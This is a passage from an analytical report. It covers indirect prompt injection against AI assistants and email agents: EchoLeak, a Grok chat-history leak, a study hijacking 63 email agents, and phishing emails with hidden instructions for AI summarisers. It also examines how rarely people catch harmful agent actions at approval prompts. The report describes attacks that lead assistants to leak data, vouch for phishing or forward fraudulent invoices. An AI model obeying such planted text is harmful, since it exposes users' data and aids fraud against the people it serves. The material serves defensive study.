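None of the disclosures includes a success rate. Researchers can show that a flaw exists without reporting how many attempts failed. The success of a real attack would depend on the chances that Copilot retrieves the email, that the model obeys it, and that the route for sending data out is still open. Aim Labs acknowledged that it didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally. Even a low success rate would be little comfort, because email costs almost nothing to send and the attacker can send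 more.

The reports of no exploitation deserve some weight, especially Microsoft's, because Microsoft runs the servers and can look for traces that customers can't see. After EchoLeak, it said that attackers had accessed no user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, and its SearchLeak notice says "No" under exploitation. But outsiders can't judge from a "No" how thoroughly anyone looked. Cato's statement about ReLeak is weaker evidence, since a security firm knows mainly about its own customers and what others have told it. Victims are unlikely to report an attack, because they would have seen only a normal-looking answer or, at worst, a missing picture.

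The remaining flaws are even harder to count. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft published notices of at least two other Copilot flaws that could expose information. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the notice for CVE-2026-26164, which has a score of 7.5 and requires no user interaction. The notice describes the flaw in one sentence and doesn't show whether the attack began with an email, what Copilot read, or how the data would have left. Microsoft's notices for CVE-2026-26129, EchoLeak and SearchLeak have the same title. EchoLeak and SearchLeak are well understood only because the outside researchers who found them published the details.

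## Do other assistants have the same gap, and is anyone exploiting it?

Google, which makes Gemini, has the same problem as Microsoft. Google (2025) warned that attackers can hide instructions in emails, documents and calendar invitations to make an AI system leak data or take other unwanted actions. Writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) said that such attacks may be possible even without direct input from the user, and that the problem can't be solved once and for all.

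Google was describing a type of attack, not a particular leak. Outside researchers who tested other products usually found that the assistant took the harmful step without asking anyone, as EchoLeak and ReLeak showed for Copilot. The user's part in the attack varied more. In one case the user picked the hostile item, and in others the attacker needed the user to believe what the assistant reported.

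### Grok and the page the user picked

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. A user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains instructions from an attacker. Grok follows them, and the user's chat history goes to the attacker. The user gets no warning and has nothing to approve.

EchoLeak worked because Copilot retrieved an email the employee had not chosen. Grok's user did choose the page, so the first of the seven claims, that the user chooses what the assistant reads, was true here. Choosing the page gave no protection, because people pick a page for its apparent subject and ask for a summary to avoid reading all of it.

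The victim doesn't have to click on anything but does have to point Grok at the hostile page, so Adversa AI's label for the attack, "zero-click", fits less well than it did for EchoLeak. This matters to an attacker, who can email a chosen employee but has to wait for someone to visit a web page or lure them there.

Adversa AI, which sells security testing and protection for AI agents, told xAI about the flaw in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. Adversa withheld the working attack text, and it describes a demonstration, not a theft from real users.

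Adversa AI also tried the underlying technique on Gemini, but in that test the hostile request came directly from the user. Gemini produced content it normally refuses to write, which is a failure of its content rules, and no third party's data leaked. Adversa AI's success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer.

### Sixty-three email agents

The broadest test of email agents is *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study by university researchers of applications that connect a language model to a working mailbox. In the 2026 version, the researchers tested 63 applications and hijacked all of them. In each case, an email from an outsider got the agent to find private messages and expose them. The researchers owned the mailboxes and had made up the private messages.

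The researchers ran each application with six models and kept trying until they succeeded, so a result of 100% means that the attacks eventually worked, not that every hostile email did. Those 378 combinations took 696 attempts, so about 54% of attempts worked. Attacks took 1.4 attempts on average against applications running DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 against those running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may resist better, but a model that only raises the average from one or two emails to two or three does little to stop an attacker.

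Wu and colleagues drew their sample from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models, and kept the applications they could get running with a test mailbox. The result is therefore weak evidence about Copilot, Gemini or ChatGPT, whose makers have large security teams and add extra layers of filtering. It is better evidence about what happens when a smaller developer connects a capable model to an inbox.

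Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. All four framework makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. When the study came out, the flaws had received 16 catalogue numbers and were still unfixed, so the researchers withheld the product names. Withholding them protects users from copycat attacks, but users can't learn from the study whether their own email agent is affected.

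### Twelve requests for confirmation

In the same study, Wu and colleagues took a rare measurement of how often an agent under attack stops to ask the user. They ran 480 controlled trials across the four frameworks, and the attack succeeded in 353 (74%). Of the 127 failures, 12 happened because the agent asked the user for confirmation or further authorisation, and 16 because the model refused outright. Most of the rest happened because the model did not believe the email or the agent bungled the task.

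These figures give a rough value for *q*, the chance that the assistant asks a person before the harm occurs. In 365 trials the attack either went through or paused for a person, and it paused in 12:

*q* = 12 / (353 + 12) = 0.033, or about 3%.

Some of the successful attacks aimed only to produce a misleading answer, so the agent had nothing to ask about. Leaving out those 95 trials raises *q* to only 12/270, or about 4%. The researchers counted all 12 requests as failed attacks, which assumes the user would have refused. If users refused 45% of the time, the illustrative rate used earlier, the stop rate would be about 0.033 × 0.45, or 1.5%.

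So confirmation stopped some attacks, but very few. Wu and colleagues attribute the 12 cases to how the agents had been set up, not to the model recognising an attack. A developer could therefore raise *q* a great deal by requiring approval before every risky action, but the researchers point out that constant approvals disrupt the automation people wanted.

Four general defences that changed the model's instructions or marked outside text left the attacks' success rate between 71% and 73%. Progent, a tool that restricts what an agent may do according to its task, cut it to 27%. The researchers' own check, which ran before the agent acted, blocked all 480 attacks, though they had designed it with this particular attack in mind.

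### When the assistant misleads the person

An attacker can sometimes deceive the user instead of bypassing them. In July 2025, IT Brew reported that hidden text in an email could make a "summarize this email" feature show a false security alert. The user asks for the summary and decides whether to act on the alert, and no data has left before then. But the user bases that decision on information from the attacker, presented under the name of a tool the user trusts.

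Criminals have started to combine prompt injection with ordinary phishing. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Barracuda made public on 7 October 2026. The emails looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. The emails also contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. If the recipient ignored the message, an assistant that followed those instructions could call it legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, and so send the recipient back to it.

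Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the summarising AI to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. The assistant would not need access to the payment system, because an employee would make the change. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) includes the software developer Apollo Raines's observation that people have learned to distrust email but not their assistants. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details. That should help if the approver rings the supplier, but much less if they check the request against the assistant's summary.

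A second campaign targeted agents that can forward mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the email-security company Sublime Security observed the campaign on 22 October 2026. Financial controllers received fake invoices for about $88,000 in emails that impersonated their company's founders or chief executive. Each email contained hidden instructions for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the same company, apparently so that accounts payable would process the invoice.

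No data would leave the company in that attack, so a rule against sending mail to outsiders would not have stopped it. The harm would come later, when someone in accounts saw an invoice that a colleague had apparently passed on. A person would still approve the payment, but the agent would have made the invoice look more routine than it was.

| Case | What came in | What started the reading | Was the user asked? | What could leave or change | Status |
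|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, tested by Adversa AI | A web page | The user asked for a summary of it | No | The user's chat history | Reported to xAI in June 2026; still worked on 19 August |
| 63 email agents, tested by Wu and colleagues | An email | The agent processed the mailbox | In 12 of 480 controlled trials | Private mail could leave; the agent could send or delete messages | 22 of 67 vendors acknowledged it; unfixed at publication |
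| False alert, reported by IT Brew | An email | The user asked for a summary of it | No, but the user could ignore the alert | The summary | Press report, July 2025 |
| Phishing with a second target, reported by Mascellino | An email | The user asked for a summary of the inbox | No, but the user still had to open the attachment | The summary, and then login details | Found in real mail; published 7 October 2026 |
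| Invoice fraud, described by Trent | An email | An agent read the mailbox | Depends on the agent | Where the invoice went | Found in real mail, 22 October 2026 |

### Hostile text on the web

The last two rows show that criminals are trying to exploit the gap, but not whether they are succeeding. A hidden instruction does harm only if an assistant reads it, obeys it and has the power to do something damaging. Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory covers only the text of these instructions, not how assistants responded to them.

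The April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues gives the best count for the open web. Their main source, a crawl from October 2025, contained such instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight for every million addresses checked. They found the rest of their 15,387 instructions through targeted searches of internet-connected servers, so those can't be used to estimate how common such text is.

In the crawl, website operators had written 81% of the instructions, and visitors leaving comments or forum posts had written less than 2%. So the attack OpenAI warns about, in which a stranger plants instructions in a review on an otherwise honest site, does occur on the open web but accounts for a small share of the instructions found.

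How much of this was malicious depends on how the word is defined. Khodayari and colleagues classify between 58% and 68% of the instructions as offensive; the exact share is unclear because one instruction can fall into several categories. But most of the offensive ones only try to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as a string of random numbers. A site owner who objects to companies copying their pages might regard that as self-defence. Another 4,093 instructions were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was an AI.

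Instructions resembling EchoLeak were rare. Only 13 of the 15,387 (less than 0.1%) were attempts to extract data. Nine targeted the operator's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 were attempts to trigger commands, such as one to delete a database.

The count is a minimum. The researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording or in languages other than English. They could not see pages behind a login, and they could have missed hostile text that a website shows only to AI agents. The study also didn't cover email, where an attacker targeting a particular company would be more likely to put the text.

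Google published a similar scan of public web pages in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to sort the results, and had people check what remained. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few mostly unsophisticated attempts to steal data. Attackers had not made significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

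Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase may be from a very low base. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more on an attacker's behalf and attackers can use AI agents to cut their costs.

Neither scan shows that an assistant followed one of these instructions while working for a real user. The closest evidence comes from the summarising trials by Khodayari and colleagues, where compliance was low, but the models tested could only write a summary and had no tools. In six of the trials, the model correctly identified the instruction as malicious and then followed it, so a warning in an assistant's answer doesn't prove that the attack failed.

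### Hostile text in email, and who has been harmed

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported in July, well before the October campaign, that the company's analysts had already found emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Other security companies saw little of this for some time. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described attacks on agents that manage mailboxes as mostly "proof of concept" and expected few real ones until such agents became common.

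Scholten and Filar (2026) said in June, in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, that almost all the prompt injection Sublime was finding in real mail was hidden text intended to make security software classify a phishing email as harmless. This text targets spam filters, not assistants with access to anyone's files. Even against filters, the method has had little success so far. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work".

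These reports are easy to misread because they use terms differently. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for hidden text that misleads a security filter and "direct" for text containing instructions for an email agent. Most researchers would call both indirect, since neither comes from the user. A rise in Sublime's "indirect" category would not mean more people were attacking assistants.

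More signs of interest in assistants themselves appeared in the second half of 2026. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, and the two campaigns followed in October. But there is no public evidence that either campaign worked. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was. Sublime tried the invoice email on several models, and according to Trent some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised it and advised reporting the message. The fraudsters wanted the agent to forward the invoice, which none of these responses did.

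Hidden text in an email may not reach the model. Arntz notes that this depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email, so the same message could be dangerous to one assistant but not to another.

Attacks on assistants also seem to have been rare, at least until the autumn. In May, Bertiger and Wescott wrote that they seldom saw the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines, and put it at less than 1%, without saying of what. Sublime's low estimate is more believable because the company sells protection against these attacks and would gain from exaggerating the threat. But as with Copilot, a successful leak could go unnoticed.

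The lack of proven harm may also be due more to the attackers' methods than to the strength of the assistants. Most of the instructions on the web follow stock templates, and stock attacks seldom work. When Wu and colleagues tested email agents, four stock attacks succeeded in only 5% to 8% of trials, while an attack the researchers wrote specifically for email agents succeeded in 74%. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing classifiers also missed more than 90% of the messages used in that attack. Large mail providers run different filters, but the attack also worked through ten public email services, including Gmail and Outlook, in fewer than two attempts on average.

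## When people are asked to approve an action, how often do they catch a bad one?

Email agents under attack rarely asked their users anything. How much the few requests protected users depends on *c*, the chance that a person refuses a harmful action when asked. The 45% used for *c* so far comes from one study by Hossain and colleagues, and a much larger experiment has since found a far lower figure. That experiment, like most other research on approval prompts, tested people using a coding agent, because coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

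### One dangerous command per session

For most of its history, Claude Code asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those prompts with an automatic reviewer on most of its plans and published an experiment in support of the change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

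Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%.

The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and 137 that they also refused. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so 110 got past both. That refusal rate, about 5%, was lower than the testers' usual rate. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

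It's hard to know how far 13.6% applies to real work. The testers had no project to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do any damage. A developer connected to a company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier to catch than many real ones, such as the ordinary-looking request in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example.

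Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Some of the 143 may have recognised the danger, and others may have refused a lot of prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the fall could reflect who got that far, although the research on repeated warnings gives good reason to think that much of it is real.

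Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it makes the automatic reviewer and was about to turn it on for most customers. Still, Simon Willison, a software developer who has often warned about prompt injection, found the result for people easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real", but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that the reviewer protects against prompt injection.

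The experiment measured how people behave on average, and a careful person can do better. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic conceded that someone who carefully checks every action might lose some safety by switching to the automatic reviewer. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The refusal rate in Hossain and colleagues' study was more than three times as high. That study used different tasks and bad actions, so the two figures suggest that *c* depends heavily on the situation, but they don't give a range for any particular product. If people refused 13.6% of the requests from the email agents that asked in about 3% of attacks, they would stop about 0.4% of attacks, compared with 1.5% under the earlier assumption.

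### What can a 97% approval rate tell us?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. The March account gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the rate is weak evidence, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse that one and approve the other 999, for an approval rate of 99.9%. Someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. More generally, let *h* be the share of prompts that are harmful and *f* the chance that the user refuses a harmless one. Then:

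approval rate = 1 − *h* × *c* − (1 − *h*) × *f*

When *h* is 0.001, the term containing *c* is at most 0.001. If two users refuse harmless requests equally often, but one catches every harmful request and the other catches only 13.6% of them, their approval rates will differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 of every 1,000 prompts, and under the same assumption at most one of those 30 is harmful. They would refuse the other 29 or more for different reasons, such as the agent taking a clumsy approach or misunderstanding the task. This fits the reasons developers give for stepping in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run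 a risky or destructive command.

Nobody knows the real value of *h*, and it will differ between a hobby project and a company under attack. But unless harmful prompts are common, you can't tell a careful user from a careless one by their approval rate. That requires planting a bad request and seeing whether the user approves it, so the experiment is better evidence than the usage figures, despite its artificial setting. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have started making more sensible requests.

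Anthropic's stronger comparison is with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so the same users do object when they have something substantial to judge. But a plan is much more likely than a single command to differ from what the user had in mind, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure lost attention either.

The clearest usage data are about how often people turn off approval prompts, entirely or for some commands. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point turned off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. About half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows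 any Python program to run, for example, in practice allows almost anything.

These choices reduce *q*, the chance that the agent asks for approval. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and harmful actions are equally likely in every session, *q* can't be higher than 0.75. With the testers' refusal rate of 0.136, the stop rate would be at most 0.75 × 0.136, or about 10%.

### What users say they do

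People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment found them to be. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

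Most respondents said they vary their attention according to the risk. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This would be sensible if people could reliably recognise risky requests at a glance, but 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the dangerous commands that should have prompted this scrutiny.

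In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64% of developers admitted that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% often approve this way, and the least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%. The most common type is also the most useful to someone trying to steal data, because the data needs a route out of the assistant's environment.

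Developers who reviewed their agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who thoroughly reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can miss a harmful action because the action may leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent could send a password file to a stranger and still produce a flawless program.

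Knowing about the dangers was not associated with more care either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the researchers treat its associations as exploratory, so it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that publicity about attacks will by itself make users read their approval prompts.

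### One harmful prompt among two hundred

The experimental figures allow a rough estimate for a long session. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times, and one of those requests, at a random position, is harmful. The user refuses a harmful request 17% of the time if it is among the first 50 and 5% of the time after that. There is a one-in-four chance that it comes in the first 50 and a three-in-four chance that it comes later, so:

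(50/200) × 0.17 + (150/200) × 0.05 = 0.0425 + 0.0375 = 0.08

The user would stop the harmful action about 8% of the time. More than half of those catches would come in the first quarter of the session. If the user stayed as alert as at the start, they would stop it 17% of the time.

Real attention presumably declines gradually rather than dropping suddenly at the fifty-first prompt, and a break may restore some of it. An attacker may also be able to improve on random timing. Injected instructions take effect when the agent reads them, so if an attacker could get the agent to read them late in a long task, the user would refuse 5% of the time.

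### Why attention to prompts declines

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, in people who click through computer warnings, examine X-rays or supervise automatic equipment. The decline in how often people catch problems has more than one cause.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. A review of research on computer warnings, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Spending less time on a familiar message is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when a new message looks like the old one, as when a familiar approval box contains a dangerous command.

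Researchers led by Anthony Vance at Brigham Young University studied habituation over a longer period. In their field study, described in BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*, participants had to install and evaluate three Android apps a day for 15 days. Each time they chose an app, a warning listed the permissions it requested, so a participant who completed the study saw 45 warnings. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the three weeks went on, but the decline was much slower among participants whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Boredom with the study would have affected both groups, so the sameness of the warnings must have contributed to the decline.

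People searching for something also miss it more often when it rarely appears, even if they have as much time as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early laboratory study in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect also occurs in professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 breast X-rays to the regular caseload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the X-rays showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists saw were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 X-rays in a single session, where half of the cases were positive, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed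 in the clinic were found by all six. Rarity was not the only difference, since the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, but one would expect people to try harder, and so miss fewer cancers, when the patients seem real.

People might miss more targets because they become less able to tell them from harmless items, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. When targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets showed no consistent change. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report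 larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Someone using an agent gets similar feedback, because an approval seems correct when the command runs and nothing visibly goes wrong. This happens even if the command quietly leaks a file.

As a model gets better at resisting injected instructions, harmful requests become rarer and users become less prepared for those that remain. Improving the model is still worthwhile. If users already approve 86% of harmful requests, that rate can't rise much further, and halving the number of such requests would reduce the harm by about 42% even if users then approved every one. But a vendor can't assume that users will keep refusing the same share of harmful requests as the model improves, so it can't count the model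 and user approval as two independent layers of safety.

Rarity also can't fully explain Anthropic's result. The radiologists still caught 70% of the planted cancers, whereas the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. One difference is that the radiologists' job was to find cancers, while the testers' job was coding, which the prompts interrupted.

Researchers use the term automation complacency for attending to a main task at the expense of checking a machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied it with 40 people using a flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every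 ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well, whatever the system's reliability.

The last result suggests that the participants were able to check but attended to the other tasks instead. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, which simple practice did not overcome. They also concluded, as Green later did, that training does not prevent automation bias.

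An office manager who approves an assistant's emails between phone calls is in much the same position as the participants who had several tasks. An approval prompt stops the work and requires an answer, whereas a missed malfunction in the simulator produces no signal. The interruption should help with the first few prompts, but once clicking "allow" has become a habit, the manager may approve a prompt without reading it.

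### Skipped prompts and uninformative ones

The testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, so approval fatigue can't be the only problem. Some may have developed a habit of approving prompts in earlier work, and some may have trusted the test environment. Others may have read the command without understanding what it would do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The analysis helps to separate people who were never asked for approval from people who were asked but couldn't tell what they were approving. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. They covered 158 incidents of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had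 caused no known damage yet. The researchers developed their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its work.

They judged that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, often in what developers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Six reports involved both.

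In the 80 reports with automatic approval, nobody had a chance to refuse the action when it came up, so *q* was zero. Zhong and colleagues say people chose automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, so recklessness is too simple an explanation for these cases.

In the 31 reports with uninformative prompts, *q* was fine and *c* was the problem, and more attention wouldn't necessarily fix it. The prompts showed the command the agent wanted to run, but not which files the command would read, change or delete. In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The prompt displayed a long, multi-part shell script, and one of the available answers would have approved a whole class of editing commands from then on.

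The reports can't show how often users catch bad actions, because people write in public about deleted files, and someone who refused a dangerous command in time has nothing to report. Zhong and colleagues also have no separate category for users who saw a clear prompt and approved the action anyway, which is the failure that Anthropic's experiment measured. Few people would admit to this, so the reports probably understate how often it happens.

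Even when a command is short and familiar, the user may not be able to tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to approve running a project's setup script, which developers do all the time. The script can contain any code its author put there, and that author may be a stranger if the project came from one. A user who read every word of the prompt would still have to open the script to find out what they were allowing.

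## Would it help to ask less often, or to ask about something else?

People stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, and they approve bad actions when a prompt doesn't show what will happen. The obvious remedies are to ask less often and to ask a more useful question. Some evidence supports each remedy, but most of it comes from simulations and from people who had nothing at stake.

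### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when software asks a person about more and more of an agent's actions. The model gives the reviewer a capacity, *C*, which is the number of requests they can handle before tiring. The chance that they judge the *n*th request correctly is:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. The 60th review is 35 over capacity:

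*r*(60) = 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.30, or 30%

From the 65th review onwards, reliability stays at the minimum of 20%.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and the software sent the reviewer every action that scored above a threshold. If the threshold is too high, dangerous actions run without review, but if it is too low, the reviewer tires. With *C* at 25, the best threshold sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw every action. With *C* at 50, the best threshold sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw every action.

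This study used only a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed the reviewer's fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session.

Those measured rates suggest a smaller benefit. In the 200-prompt session described earlier, the user stopped the harmful action about 8% of the time. If a filter removed 150 of those prompts and always kept the harmful one, the user would still stop it only 17% of the time. A filter that sometimes removed the harmful prompt would do better than asking about everything only if it kept that prompt more than about 47% of the time (8% ÷ 17%).

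Choosing which prompts to drop may also be hard. Turan's scoring system had to flag nearly all the safe actions for review to avoid letting any dangerous one through. The test set was deliberately difficult, though, and two-thirds of its actions counted as dangerous. Filtering should be easier in ordinary work, where most requests are plainly harmless.

Asking less often might also help against an attacker who tires the reviewer on purpose by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, software that asked for approval of 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Software that asked for approval of 26% stopped the attack every time until there were about 100 harmless actions.

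### Reusing an earlier answer

Many assistants already ask less often by offering an "always allow" button. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, point out that this widens the agent's permissions without the user noticing. A user who clicks the button to let an agent search one folder for a price list may have allowed it to search the whole computer.

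*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool that makes such permissions narrower. When the agent first asks to search a folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only. Later searches there run without a prompt, but a search elsewhere triggers one. ConLeash compares each request with what the user has already allowed, looking at where the data comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the action does.

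On the researchers' own benchmark of 984 recorded tasks, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless actions run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of actions that exceeded the user's permission. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such actions (95.5%). Catching an action usually means asking the user about it, so these results concern *q*, the chance that the assistant asks before the harm. In a separate study, 15 of 16 people preferred ConLeash to ordinary prompts, but that is little evidence about *c*, the chance that they would refuse a harmful request.

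### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also settle some decisions before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach: actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

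One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an automatic reviewer had allowed eight actions in advance and left ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group began by setting four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Asked about every action | Automatic reviewer, then user | User's own rules |
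|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, their group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked about everything (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap between the rules and the automatic reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules also took time, so this group did not reliably save time overall.

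Most of the rules did not decide anything. Of the 140 that participants wrote, 114 said "ask", 16 said "never" and 10 said "allow". As a result, the software still asked about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and participants refused only 66 of them. So *q* was 199/245, or 81%, and *c* was 66/199, or 33%:

*s* = 0.81 × 0.33 = 0.27, or 27%

"Never" rules blocked another 31 actions (13%) without a prompt, bringing the total blocked to 40%. If participants had refused prompts as often as the first group did, the prompts and "never" rules together would have blocked about 61%, slightly more than in the first group. The rules therefore did less harm than the extra approvals.

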